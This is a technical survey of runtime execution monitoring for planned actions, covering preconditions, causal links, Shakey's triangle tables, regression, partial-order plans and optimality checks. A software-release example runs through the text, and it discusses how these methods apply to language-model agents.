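# Runtime monitoring of preconditions and causal links in plans executed by AI agents

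## What does a plan rely on, and how can it stop being valid without an error?

A plan is a collection of actions, usually in a fixed order, that leads from a known situation to a goal. A program called a planner finds the plan, and an executor carries it out. The planner works from a description of the world, but that description may be wrong, or the world may change after the planner has finished. Execution monitoring means checking, while the plan runs, whether the observed world still meets the requirements of the rest of the plan. Some work, including *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) and *Monitoring Plan Execution in Partially Observable Stochastic Worlds* (Wang, 2014), also counts repairing a broken plan as part of monitoring, but the check has to come first.

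The problem appeared as soon as planners were used to control a physical robot. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a group at SRI built Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that the state after Shakey carried out a plan often differed from the one the planner expected, because the robot's model of the world, its effectors, or both were inadequate. Most earlier work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where actions have exactly the effects described. Shakey needed an extra program to decide after each step whether the plan was still on track. An exact match between the actual and predicted states was unrealistic and unnecessary, since most facts about a room don't affect whether the plan will succeed, but it is hard to identify the few that do.

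STRIPS, the planner the group wrote for Shakey, assumed that only one action could occur at a time, that nothing changed except through the planned actions, and that actions were effectively instantaneous. Wang observes of classical planning generally that, under assumptions like these, an executor can run a correct plan from start to finish without monitoring. These assumptions fail for a robot in an office, and just as badly for a language-model agent, a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Such an agent can test code, copy a database and put a new version of a program online while other people work on the same files.

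### A software release as a plan

The standard definitions are short. In the version that Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, give, a state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold when it starts for it to work as intended, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Leaving aside preconditions that require a fact to be false, write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in state s if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the state after it is

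$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. A plan is valid in a given state if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. The same test applies to the remaining actions and the current state at any point during a run.

Take a team that wants to release a new version of its software. The plan has four actions.

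| Action | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| a1: test the code | none | tested |
| a2: back up the database | none | backup |
| a3: migrate the database | backup | migrated |
| a4: deploy the new version | tested, migrated | live |

Migrating the database changes its structure to the form the new version expects, and deploying puts that version into service. The team wants the new version running and a copy of the old data, so the goal is {live, backup}. The run starts from a state with none of these facts and passes through {tested}, {tested, backup} and {tested, backup, migrated} to {tested, backup, migrated, live}. The plan is valid because each action's preconditions hold when it runs and the last state contains the goal.

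Here, "tested" means that the code as it now stands has passed the tests. This is different from the fact that the tests ran on Tuesday morning, which will stay true even if the code changes.

### Causal links and threats

The sequence of states shows that the plan works, but not which actions depend on which. A causal link records such a dependency as a triple (producer, condition, consumer), meaning that the producer makes the condition true for the consumer. *LOGIV* (2026), a system for long robot tasks, uses a program to derive the links. For each precondition of an action, the program searches backwards for the nearest action that makes it true, with nothing in between that makes it false again. An artificial START node supplies the conditions that are true from the beginning, and the goal is treated as a consumer after the last action.

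In the release, the search for a producer of "tested" starts at a4 and moves back to a1, passing the migration and the backup because neither produces it. The four actions and the goal have a total of five requirements, so there are five links. Each link has a protection interval, the time between producer and consumer during which the condition must stay true.

| Causal link | Actions inside its protection interval |
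|---|---|
| (a1, tested, a4) | a2, a3 |
| (a2, backup, a3) | none |
| (a2, backup, goal) | a3, a4 |
| (a3, migrated, a4) | none |
| (a4, live, goal) | none |

An interval with no action inside it can still last a long time, for instance if a3 has to wait for the weekend.

The links also show how much of the order is essential. The backup must precede the migration and the migration must precede the deployment, but the tests only have to come before the deployment, so a1 could go in any of three places. Running the tests just before a4 would shorten the time that "tested" has to stay true, but a test failure would then appear only after the database had been migrated. In *LOGIV*, the links permit orders that may not work, because a moved action can destroy what another action has produced, so the system checks the order during execution.

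A threat is an action or outside event that can make a linked condition false within its protection interval. None of the four release actions deletes anything, so none of them is a threat. When a plan's own actions do include threats, the planner can often remove them by reordering the actions, but reordering cannot prevent outside events. According to Reece and Tate's *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, a planner uses causal structure to prevent interactions within the plan, whereas an execution agent cannot stop other agents from interfering. The execution agent can only detect the interference after it happens.

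These ideas developed over about twenty years. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described each action by a name, preconditions and effects, with an "add list" and a "delete list", and assumed that every fact an action does not mention stays unchanged. Protection came from HACKER, an MIT program that wrote and debugged small programs for stacking blocks. Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) works through an example in which the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER first puts A on B and protects that fact. It then has to clear the top of B to move it, which would mean lifting A off again, so the run halts with the error "PROTECTION VIOLATION". HACKER repairs the program by putting B on C first. Tate (1983) traces the way his planner NONLIN handles interactions back to this mechanism, through his earlier planner INTERPLAN. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester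 and Rosenblitt (1991) turned Tate's procedure into a simple algorithm that they describe as sound and complete. Reece and Tate attach the name "causal links" to McAllester and Rosenblitt's work.

### One change, three executors

Suppose that a1 and a2 have run, and the state is {tested, backup}. A colleague now changes the code. The new code has not passed any tests, so the state becomes {backup}. The next action, the migration (a3), is still applicable and would lead to {backup, migrated}. The deployment (a4) is not applicable in that state because "tested" is missing. The remaining plan, a3 followed by a4, therefore became invalid when the code changed, although no tool has returned an error.

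The outcome depends on what the executor checks. The table compares an executor that checks nothing, one that checks the next action's preconditions just before running it, and one that monitors every causal link whose protection interval is open. We assume the third detects the edit immediately.

| | No checks | Preconditions of the next action | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague edits the code | no reaction | no reaction | alarm on (a1, tested, a4) |
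| a3 is due | migrates | finds "backup", migrates | holds the migration back |
| a4 is due | deploys, reports success | finds "tested" false, stops | not reached |
| Version in service | new, untested | old | old |
| Database | migrated | migrated | unchanged |

Without checks, all four tool calls report success and users get code that nobody has tested. The deployment tool deploys whatever code it finds, and the precondition exists only in the plan. Checking the goal at the end would not help, because the new version is live and the backup exists, which satisfies {live, backup}. The team cared about testing, but "tested" is in the plan only as a precondition of a4 and appears nowhere in the plan after a4.

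The precondition check prevents this outcome. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot planner, the code that runs an action first tests whether the action's preconditions hold. If they don't, it reports a failure before computing any route. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) puts a similar check in front of a language model's tool calls. A validator compares the arguments with the tool's input schema, then tests the current preconditions and the application's authorization rules. In the release, such a check keeps the untested code out of service, but it still lets the migration run after the deployment has become impossible. The old version then runs against a database built for the new one. Depending on the migration, that may be harmless or it may take the service down, and recovery may require restoring the backup.

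Link monitoring avoids the half-finished state because it reacts when "tested" is lost. At that point, {backup} lacks only "tested". Rerunning the tests restores it if the new code passes, and the plan is then valid again.

In Reece and Tate's design, the execution agent receives the causal structure along with the plan and creates one monitor for each record in that structure. Each monitor holds a condition, its expected value, the actions that can supply it and the action that requires it. The monitor becomes active when execution reaches the start of its interval and expires when execution passes the end. Whenever the agent's model of the world changes, the agent compares the new value with the expected one in every active monitor for the changed condition. It ignores a mismatch until every action that can supply the condition has run, because the condition may not hold yet.

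They justify the extra machinery by arguing that an executor that tests conditions only before and after each action may discover a problem too late to repair it. If one action uses an effect that another produced days earlier, the executor won't learn that the effect has been lost until the later action is due. This argument is persuasive where the intervals are long or where, as in the release, a consequential step happens during them. It is weaker elsewhere: if the colleague had edited the code during the migration, the link monitor too would have stopped with a migrated database. The monitor can also stop a plan unnecessarily. Deployment needs "tested" only when it starts, so if the colleague undid the edit while the migration was running, stopping would delay the plan without preventing a failure.

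Precondition checks can also miss a lost condition, whatever their timing, when only the goal still needs it. Suppose the code in the same plan stays unchanged, but someone deletes the backup after the migration to free disk space. The deployment needs "tested" and "migrated", which both hold, so every precondition check passes and the new version goes live without the backup the team asked for. Monitoring the link (a2, backup, goal) detects the loss when it happens, while a final check of the goal detects it after the deployment.

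Checking effects is also common. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) attaches small functions to its actions to test whether each action had its expected effects, and it makes a new plan if an action fails. This would catch a backup script that wrote an empty file, but not the colleague's edit, because the check on a1 ran while "tested" was still true.

### Failures of an action, a plan and a run

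It helps to keep three kinds of trouble apart by asking what has gone wrong: an action, the plan or the whole run.

An action failure occurs when an action does not bring about its effects. For example, a test run crashes, or a backup stops halfway because the disk is full. The tool usually returns an error, and when it does not, checking the effects can reveal the problem.

A plan is silently invalid when it has stopped being valid but no action has reported an error. The release plan is silently invalid from the edit onwards, although it has caused no harm yet and perhaps won't if the colleague restores the old code in time.

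A run fails silently when it ends with the wrong result and no error, often with a report of success. If the plan has silently become invalid, an executor without checks continues to a silent failure, while one that checks preconditions stops visibly, though late.

An action failure and an outside change can leave the same state. If "tested" is false after a1, either the code failed its tests or it passed and somebody then changed it. Reece and Tate distinguish these cases by first checking whether the producer succeeded. If it failed, their protection monitor leaves the failure to another component, since nothing interfered with the plan. If it succeeded, something in the environment must have made the condition false. The remedy depends on the cause, because code that fails its tests needs fixing, whereas changed code may only need another test run.

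A plan can also fail silently while remaining valid. *SIMMER* (2026) uses a simulator to check plans that language models write for kitchen tasks. The simulator detects immediate failures during the run, then searches the final state for latent failures, such as an appliance left on or food still contaminated from when it was raw. Latent failures come from omissions and unsafe orderings that violate no individual precondition. A link monitor would not catch them. If neither the goal nor any action requires the stove to be off, there is no link for that condition, and the plan stays valid under its own model throughout.

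Another safeguard is a strict standard for success. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, a separate verification follows each call meant to complete a request, and the request stays open if the verifier cannot decide whether a requirement holds. However, the verifier may be the same language model that made the call, so it could well make the same mistakes.

### What every monitor presupposes

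A monitor needs a model of the actions and a way to observe the facts in that model. Both are harder to get than the release example suggests.

The monitor checks only the conditions included in the model. Fritz recalls that nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its intended effects, a difficulty John McCarthy named the qualification problem in 1977. The migration in the example needs a backup, but it also needs enough disk space, valid credentials and no other migration running at the same time, among other things.

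A richer model does not fully solve the problem, because most changes in the world do not matter. Fritz points out that the artificial domains in the planning literature include only relevant features, so almost any difference between expectation and observation affects the plan. Outside those domains, an agent observes many events that have no connection to its task, but they can't simply be left out of the model because some would matter in other circumstances. If the colleague had corrected a spelling mistake in the user manual, the files would differ from what the agent last saw, but the plan would be as valid as before. A monitor therefore has to judge each difference against the remaining plan. The Shakey group did this by regression, working backwards from the goal through the remaining actions, and stored the results in what they called triangle tables.

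There is also no sensor that measures whether code has been tested, so someone has to tie that fact to something a program can read. For example, a program can store a fingerprint of the code when the test runs and later compare it with a fingerprint of the current code. This comparison is quick, and it detects the colleague's edit because the edit changes the fingerprint. Without a check like this, a language-model agent has only the output of the old test run, which the edit doesn't change. Experiments are needed to determine how often agents miss such changes.

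Some executors do not observe effects. *EvoPlan* takes an action's effects from its written planning model and does not separately certify that each robot skill achieves them. This is reasonable when the skills are dependable, but a later precondition check may then test the model's prediction instead of the actual state of the world. The original STRIPS monitor had a related weakness. Fikes and Nilsson concede that it assumed the robot's sensor feedback was correct, and it did not gather more data when it could not tell whether a condition held.

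Reece and Tate also acknowledge a limitation of their monitors, which do no sensing. The monitors react when new information enters the agent's model of the world, so they need very little computation but depend on how often something else updates that model. In the release, the link monitor holds back the migration only if the edit is recorded in the model before a3 starts. If the edit is never recorded, the precondition check on a4 reads the same outdated model, finds "tested" there, and lets the deployment through.

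## How does a monitor work out which conditions the rest of a plan needs?

A monitor has to know which facts the remaining actions depend on, and this set of facts changes with every step. A program can compute the set for each step before execution starts, using the action descriptions and the goal. It can trace each precondition back to the action that supplies it, or it can work backwards from the goal and note what must hold before each action. For a plan with a fixed order, both methods give the same conditions. When the order is flexible, they can differ, and a broken causal link may not stop the plan from succeeding.

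### Tracing each condition to its producer

In a plan with a fixed order, the program finds the causal links by the backward search described earlier, one action at a time from each requirement. If it meets an action that adds the fact, it records a link from that action and stops. If it meets an action that deletes the fact, the plan cannot work, because the fact will be false when the consumer starts. The plan also fails if the program reaches START and the fact does not hold there. (This assumes that no action both adds and deletes the same fact.)

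Link extraction therefore also tests the plan. If every requirement has a link, every precondition will hold when its action starts, and no action inside a protection interval deletes the linked condition. The release plan takes nine lookups: three to trace "tested" from the deployment (a4) back to the tests (a1), three to trace "backup" from the goal back to a2, and one for each of the other three links.

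Some planners record causal links while they plan. The textbook chapter *Partial-Order Planning* describes an algorithm that adds an action only to achieve a precondition already in the plan, so the reason for each action is recorded when the action is added. If a planner returns only a list of actions, the links must be extracted afterwards.

At any point in the run, the rest of the plan needs the facts on the open links, which are the links whose producer has run and whose consumer has not. After a1 and a2 have run, three links are open: (a1, tested, a4), (a2, backup, a3) and (a2, backup, goal), so the rest of the plan needs {tested, backup}.

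### Shakey's triangle tables

The group that built the robot Shakey arranged the same information in a table. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version, along with PLANEX, the program that carried out the robot's plans. The table has a row for each consumer and a column for each producer. A cell holds the facts that the column's action adds and the row's action needs, so each entry is a causal link, although that term came two decades later. The table for the release plan is below, with dashes for empty cells.

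| Needed by | START | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: test | – | | | | |
| a2: back up | – | – | | | |
| a3: migrate | – | – | backup | | |
| a4: deploy | – | tested | – | migrated | |
| goal | – | – | backup | – | live |

To find what the plan needs just before a3, the monitor takes the columns for START, a1 and a2, which have already run, and the rows for a3, a4 and the goal, which are still to come. The rectangle where they meet contains "backup" twice and "tested" once, so the plan from a3 onwards needs {backup, tested}. The group called such a rectangle a kernel. Every action has one, and so does the goal.

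After each action, PLANEX looks for the latest kernel whose facts all hold, starting with the goal. If the goal holds, it stops. Otherwise, it carries out the action for the kernel it found. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan. This lets the robot repeat an action that failed and skip an action whose results are already there.

Checking took a lot of computation, because PLANEX had to call a theorem prover to decide whether a fact followed from the robot's model of the world. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that a typical model had about 160 formulas, for seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. PLANEX therefore scanned the table cell by cell, roughly from left to right and from the bottom up, and one failed entry ruled out every kernel that contained it. Suppose the release is in the state {backup} after the colleague's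 edit. In the goal row, "backup" holds but "live" does not, so the goal does not hold. In the row above, "tested" does not hold, and its cell belongs to the kernels for a2, a3 and a4, so this one failure rules out all three. Only the kernel for a1 remains, and it always holds because it is empty.

Fikes traces how he expected a longer run to go. Shakey is to push three boxes together, but its model omits a box standing in its path, lists a closed door as open, and doesn't show that two of the three boxes are already side by side. On the way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unknown one, photographs it and adds it to the model. The same kernel still holds, so PLANEX repeats the action along a new route. The first box is not where the model placed it, so the robot takes another photograph and corrects its position. The corrected model shows that the first two boxes are together, so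 PLANEX skips that push and sends the robot to fetch the third. The robot then finds the door closed. No kernel holds now, so STRIPS produces a five-action detour through another room that leads back to the last step of the original plan.

The 1972 version replaced many of the names in the plan with variables. If the plan calls for pushing a particular box under a window and another box is already there, the other box satisfies the condition and PLANEX can continue. If the table had named the first box, the condition would have been false. Fikes and colleagues designed their five test problems to show how stored plans help with later planning, so the problems do not measure how often the monitor kept a run from failing.

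### Working backwards from the goal

A program can also compute the kernels without the table. Fikes gives the rule: begin with the facts used to prove the goal, and for each action, going backwards, drop what the action adds and include what it requires. Later work calls this regression. If need(i) is the set of facts that must hold just before action $a_i$, and need(n+1) is the goal of a plan with n actions, then

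$$\mathrm{need}(i) = (\mathrm{need}(i+1) \setminus \mathrm{add}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a_i),$$

provided that $a_i$ deletes nothing in need(i+1). If it does, no state makes the plan work from that action onwards. Fikes could leave out the deletion test because STRIPS had already shown that the plan worked.

For the release, the calculation takes four steps.

| Point in the plan | Calculation | Facts that must hold |
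|---|---|---|
| At the end | the goal | live, backup |
| Before a4 | remove live; include tested, migrated | backup, tested, migrated |
| Before a3 | remove migrated; include backup | backup, tested |
| Before a2 | remove backup | tested |
| Before a1 | remove tested | nothing |

The regressed condition before a3 covers a3 and everything after it, so it includes "tested", which a check of a3's own preconditions leaves out.

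Fritz and McIlraith pointed out in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007) that several systems since Shakey had attached conditions of this sort to their plans, but that none had identified the conditions as regression. The planners computed them as a by-product of their search. The definition by regression does not depend on how a planner searches, so it works for a plan from any planner, provided that the action language allows regression. Fritz and McIlraith also proved that the resumption rule is correct. Their algorithm executes an action exactly when the plan from that action onwards is valid in the current situation and the plan from any later action is not. Execution therefore continues if and only if the plan is valid, assuming the model of the actions and the estimate of the current state are right.

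In the state {backup}, the rule restarts the release at a1, the first action in the plan. An executor that chose its restart point once and then ran to the end would back up the database a second time. PLANEX and the algorithm of Fritz and McIlraith avoid this by searching again after every action. If the new code passes its tests, the state becomes {tested, backup}, which satisfies the condition before a3, so they go straight to the migration.

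The rule is less helpful if somebody deletes the backup after the migration, leaving the state {tested, migrated}. The conditions before a4 and a3 both fail because "backup" is missing, but the condition before a2 holds, so the executor makes a new backup and then deploys. This is a success according to the model, but the team wanted a copy of the old data, and the new backup contains the migrated data. The fact "backup" does not record which data the copy holds. If the plan's author had made "old format" a precondition of a2 and let a3 delete it, no condition in the table would hold in this state, and the executor would ask for a new plan.

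### Monitoring a plan with a flexible order

A fixed sequence contains choices that the task does not force. Since the tests in the release can go in any of three places, the plan has three valid orders:

- a1, a2, a3, a4
- a2, a1, a3, a4
- a2, a3, a1, a4

A partial-order plan keeps all three, because it fixes the order of its actions only where the order matters.

In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (2011), Muise, McIlraith and Beck showed how to monitor every order of a partial-order plan's actions at once. They call the plan viable in a state if at least one of those orders has an ending that is valid from that state. Requiring this of every order would be too strict because the executor follows only one.

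Listing every order would take too long for a large plan, so the procedure regresses the goal through the partial order itself. It picks an action that no other action has to follow, regresses the goal through it, removes it from the plan and repeats with what is left. If several actions could come last, it follows every branch. Each step yields a condition and the action to take when that condition holds, and the procedure lists the pairs with the fewest actions left to execute first.

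| Remaining actions | Facts needed now | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| a4 | backup, tested, migrated | a4 |
| a1, a4 | backup, migrated | a1 |
| a3, a4 | backup, tested | a3 |
| a1, a3, a4 | backup | a1 |
| a3, a1, a4 | backup | a3 |
| a2, a3, a4 | tested | a2 |
| all four | nothing | a1 or a2 |

The paper's printed definition of regression probably contains a mistake that matters to anyone implementing the method. It also requires every fact an action adds to be among the facts needed afterwards. This would exclude any action with an unused side effect, and one of the paper's own test domains contains such actions.

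After the colleague's edit, the state {backup} matches two rows of equal length. In one the executor tests before migrating, and in the other it migrates, tests and deploys. Muise and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice between endings of the same length, so the executor may well migrate the database first. If the new code then fails its tests, the release is stuck in the half-finished state that link monitoring avoided when the order was fixed.

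The method is working correctly, but the model permits migrating before testing because nobody wrote down that the team wants the tests to pass first. The original sequence happened to put the tests first, and loosening the order allowed the migration to come before them. Adding an ordering rule with no stated reason is a fragile fix, because a program that later loosens the plan may drop any ordering that no precondition justifies. Making "tested" a precondition of the migration is safer. Two orders then remain, both with the tests before the migration, and from {backup} the only match of that length starts with a1.

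Muise and colleagues turn the list into a decision diagram to make the lookup fast. Each inner node tests one fact and has a branch for true and a branch for false. Each leaf holds either an action or a mark showing that no condition matches. Every path tests the facts in the same order, so paths can share nodes and no path tests a fact twice. When the state matches several conditions, the diagram returns the action from the shortest ending. In the release example, the lookup takes at most four tests, including whether the new version is already live.

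Muise and colleagues tested this on problems from five domains of the International Planning Competition, including delivery and warehouse tasks. A standard planner produced the sequences, and a second program removed unnecessary ordering constraints. On 500 random states per problem, using the diagram was 2 to 17 times faster than checking the conditions one by one, and 6 times faster on average. Both methods used the same fixed sequence, so the speedup came from the diagram rather than from flexible ordering. The time saved was sometimes only milliseconds.

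The benefit of the flexible order was measured by counting the states in which each method could find a next action. The partial-order version covered between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as the fixed sequence. The count includes states that could never occur, so the ratio is only a rough guide to robustness. In the release plan the gain would be zero, because the plan needs nothing at the start, so even a fixed sequence can always resume from some step.

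The gain is much larger for independent actions. Suppose k actions can run in any order, and each needs one fact of its own and makes one goal fact true. With two actions in the fixed order b1, b2, suppose b2's result is already present and b1 can still run, but b2's precondition no longer holds. Running b1 would reach the goal, but the fixed sequence has no condition that matches this state, because its only ending that includes b1 also includes b2. The number of combinations of facts in which the goal is already met or the plan can still reach it is $3^k$ for the flexible plan and $(k+2)\,2^{k-1}$ for the fixed one. For ten actions, that is 59,049 against 6,144. Muise and colleagues found the same exponential trend in problems of this kind with 2 to 10 actions.

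Two more domains show other advantages. In one, an action's precondition holds at the start, but another action in the plan can also supply it. At every step the simulation made a random fact false. Over 1,000 trials per method, the partial-order version always reached the goal, while the fixed sequence's chance of success fell towards zero as the plan grew. The sequence came from the planner's default order, and a better order would have succeeded every time. In the other domain, random facts became true, and the partial-order version could skip ahead in the plan. On the largest problem it needed about a quarter as many actions. Both domains were designed to bring out these effects, so the results show when flexibility helps, but the competition problems are a better guide to how much it helps in ordinary plans.

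Most of the computation happens before the plan runs. With k independent actions there are $2^k - 1$ distinct conditions, which Muise and colleagues call unwieldy above 15 actions. Building the diagram is usually the slowest step, and in the worst case the diagram can grow exponentially even for a single sequence, although they did not see this in their experiments. A monitor could also regress the goal over every possible sequence of actions, including those outside the plan, but Fritz and McIlraith reject such "universal plans" because their size grows exponentially with the number of features in the domain.

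Later research has tried to make plans even more flexible before execution begins. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) notes that established methods either keep a plan's actions unchanged or only change their parameters and remove redundant ones. It instead replaces whole subplans with others that allow more freedom in the order of actions. This gives an executor more ways to continue, including more that nobody has examined.

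### Using links to find the damaged part

An executor can use regression to find where to resume a plan, but not to identify which part of the plan no longer works because a condition has stopped holding. Two planners of the 1980s used their records of dependencies to identify that part.

*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a planner at SRI that stores a plan's rationale along with its actions. When someone reports an unexpected event, SIPE uses the rationale to find the parts of the plan that the event has broken and leaves the rest alone. To fix a problem, it can insert a new goal and call the ordinary planner to achieve it without disturbing the remaining actions. It can also shorten the plan after a lucky event. Wilkins limits his claims to the small errors that often occur with a mobile robot and says that SIPE cannot handle drastic changes. SIPE also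 depends on reports of unexpected events being correct and, to some extent, complete.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring* (Ambros-Ingerson and Steel, 1988) presents IPEM, which puts planning and monitoring into one structure. The plan begins with a special action, BEGIN, whose effects are updated to match the facts currently true in the world. When an action has produced its result, IPEM changes the link that started at that action so that it starts at BEGIN. The links from BEGIN then identify exactly the present facts on which the plan relies. If one of those facts stops being true, IPEM treats its link as a flaw to fix.

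In the release, after a1 and a2 have run, the links from BEGIN carry "tested" to a4 and "backup" to both a3 and the goal. The colleague's edit removes "tested" from BEGIN. IPEM cuts the link to a4, which leaves a4 with an unsupported precondition. It would first use a fact that already holds or an action already in the plan to supply "tested", but there is neither, so it adds a new test run before a4. The links for "backup" stay intact and the backup is not repeated. By default IPEM repairs missing support before it executes anything, but the new test run only has to come before the deployment. Both the test and the migration are ready to run, so IPEM may migrate first, for the same reason as the partial-order policy.

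Ambros-Ingerson and Steel give an example with toy blocks and a baby who keeps moving them. The plan is to put one block on top of another that is clear, but the baby covers the second block. IPEM removes the link for "clear" and connects the precondition to a different block of the same kind that is still clear. Later the robot arm knocks over part of the arrangement, and IPEM adds two new actions to recover. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel report that the system worked on numerous examples but give no measurements. They also warn that its ability to replan is "seriously limited by its locality", because it repairs the plan where it failed and may miss a better plan with a different structure.

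### When a broken link is a false alarm

For a fixed sequence in which each link runs from the nearest producer, checking all open links is equivalent to checking the regressed condition. A fact is in the regressed condition before an action if that action or a later one needs it and no action in between adds it. Its nearest producer must then come earlier in the plan, so its link is open. Conversely, if a link is open, its consumer has not yet run and no remaining action before the consumer adds the fact again, so the fact is in the regressed condition. A monitor that checks all open links therefore raises an alarm exactly when the remaining sequence has become invalid according to the model.

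A causal link can break without harm if a later action supplies the same condition before it is needed. Suppose the team adds a second test run just before the deployment, but the planner has recorded the link for "tested" from the first run. An edit during the backup breaks that link, although the second run will test the new code anyway. Regression raises no false alarm, because it drops "tested" as it works back past the second run. Reece and Tate's monitors also avoid the false alarm, because they wait until every action that can supply the condition has run.

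A flexible order causes another kind of false alarm. In the Muise domain with two suppliers, the plan may have linked a precondition to the initial state. If that fact is lost, the link breaks, but the executor only has to run the other supplier first. A monitor that treats every broken link as a failure would trigger an unnecessary repair.

The consumer may also have become unnecessary. Suppose that after the backup, a colleague migrates the database and deploys the tested version by hand, and someone then edits the code. The edit breaks the link from a1 to a4, so an executor that tracks its place in the plan will stop to deal with it. But the goal {live, backup} already holds, so the rule that searches from the end finds nothing left to do.

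Monitoring with causal links and monitoring with regression share some false alarms. Both raise an alarm when the colleague's edit makes a condition false, even if the colleague will undo it in time. Both can also raise one when a condition is more specific than the plan needs. If the table requires a particular door to be open, closing it makes the condition false even when another door leads to the same room. Using variables instead of names, as in Shakey's later tables, removes some of these alarms.

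### Checking whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can remain valid and still become a poor choice. If a road closes, a detour may still achieve the goal, but a different destination might now be easier to reach. Fritz and McIlraith extended regression to this problem. They had robot football in mind, where a team observes the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to keep its plan.

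Suppose a buyer needs four items, all from one of two markets. The round trip to the first market costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the trip to the second costs 20 and each item costs 3. The first market is cheaper, at 30 against 32. If the order rises to six items before the buyer leaves, the totals become 40 and 38. The plan to visit the first market is still valid, so a validity monitor would not react, even though the second market is now cheaper. A price change at a third market would affect neither the validity nor the cost of the plans being compared, because none of them uses that market.

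To detect such a change, the monitor has to know the alternatives. Fritz and McIlraith use a planner based on A* search, which extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost, where the estimate must never be too high. When the search ends, such a planner normally discards the partial plans it did not pursue, but this one keeps them, along with those it rejected as impossible. For each partial plan kept, it regresses the preconditions and the cost formula to the steps of the chosen plan.

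During execution, the monitor compares the observed state with the expected one and recalculates only the formulas that mention a changed fact. If the plan is still valid and no possible alternative now has a lower value, the plan is certain to be optimal. If an alternative appears to have a lower value, the monitor triggers replanning, although the alternative may turn out to be a dead end or to have a higher value than its optimistic estimate. As long as the model is right, the monitor never wrongly approves a plan, but it can raise false alarms.

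Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on 2,574 cases, made from nine purchasing problems by changing one numerical quantity by up to 50 per cent or reversing one true-or-false fact at a time. Checking was on average about 209 times faster than planning again from scratch, though it was slower in eight cases. On two problems from a scheduling domain, it was about 140 times faster on average. Much of the saving came from skipping recalculation when a change touched no relevant fact, which the monitor could do at least in part in 545 of the purchasing cases.

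The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 of the 2,574 cases and found it invalid in 105. It called for replanning in the other 684, but in 340 of those the planner found that the old plan was still the best, so about half of these alarms were false. A new plan was needed in only 449 cases, or about 17 per cent, whereas an executor that replanned after every discrepancy would have done so 2,574 times. The proportion depends on how the changes were chosen. They were made one at a time and in equal steps, but real disturbances may come in clusters or more often affect the facts that matter to the plan.

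## When should a condition be checked, and which changes are worth watching?

Once the facts a plan needs are known, the executor must decide when to check them. It can check just before an action starts, just after the action ends, or repeatedly while a causal link is open. Every check uses resources, and an early warning helps only if the executor can do more with it than with a late one.

### Before an action, after it, or throughout

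*Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) uses a toy example to show the consequences a late check can have. A robot arm has 20 seconds to build a tower with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. Each arm movement takes 2 seconds, and opening or closing the gripper takes 1 second. Block 2 is in place after 6 seconds, but it falls off half a second later.

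A robot that checks only the next action's preconditions carries on and picks up block 1. It discovers the problem at 11 seconds, when it is about to put block 1 on block 2. It then has to put block 1 down, put block 2 back and start again with block 1, so it finishes at 26 seconds. A robot that checks throughout the protection interval goes straight back for block 2 and finishes at 18.5 seconds. Of the 7.5-second difference, 4.5 seconds come from discovering the problem later and 3 from putting block 1 down. Levine calculated these times from assumed durations, for an example where carrying on makes recovery harder.

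| Time of check | Delay in detecting a lost condition | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the consumer | up to the whole protection interval | one look per precondition | few, because a condition that has returned by then passes |
| Just after the producer | detects a failed action at once, but no later loss | one look per effect | some, if the effect is slow to appear |
| Throughout the interval | the time between two looks | grows with the length of the interval | more, because some losses would have mended themselves |

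Continuous monitoring can take far more work than a precondition check. If the migration in the release plan has to wait 60 hours for the weekend to pass, a precondition check looks for the backup once, while a monitor that looks every minute does so 3,600 times. Continuous monitoring would take much less work if the storage system sent a message whenever someone deleted a file, as long as the messages arrived.

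Some effects should be checked during an action rather than just after it. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) describes how each condition should relate in time to its action. A robot has to stay at the counter while it picks up a mug. It should be holding the mug before the pick-up action ends, because a gripper that cannot close completely already has something in it. When the robot drives away from a table, the condition that it is at the table should become false during the drive. A program compares the observations with these timing rules and reports a failure when they conflict. Looser rules tolerate more delay but detect fewer failures. If an effect may appear at any time after the action, the executor can never conclude that the action has failed.

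### Generating monitors from a plan

Reece and Tate's executor turns each record of the plan's causal structure into a monitor. Each record carries a tag, so the executor can report the broken dependency to the planner.

A record can also refer to an action that the executor has not yet received. Reece and Tate consider a planner that has authority to carry out only the first part of its plan. It sends the executor that part, along with records for the conditions that the later part will need. If the release team has permission to test and back up this week but not to migrate, the executor can already protect "tested" and "backup" for the later actions. Reece and Tate report no experiment and leave open whether early detection is worthwhile when the executor has to use its sensors to keep the monitors updated.

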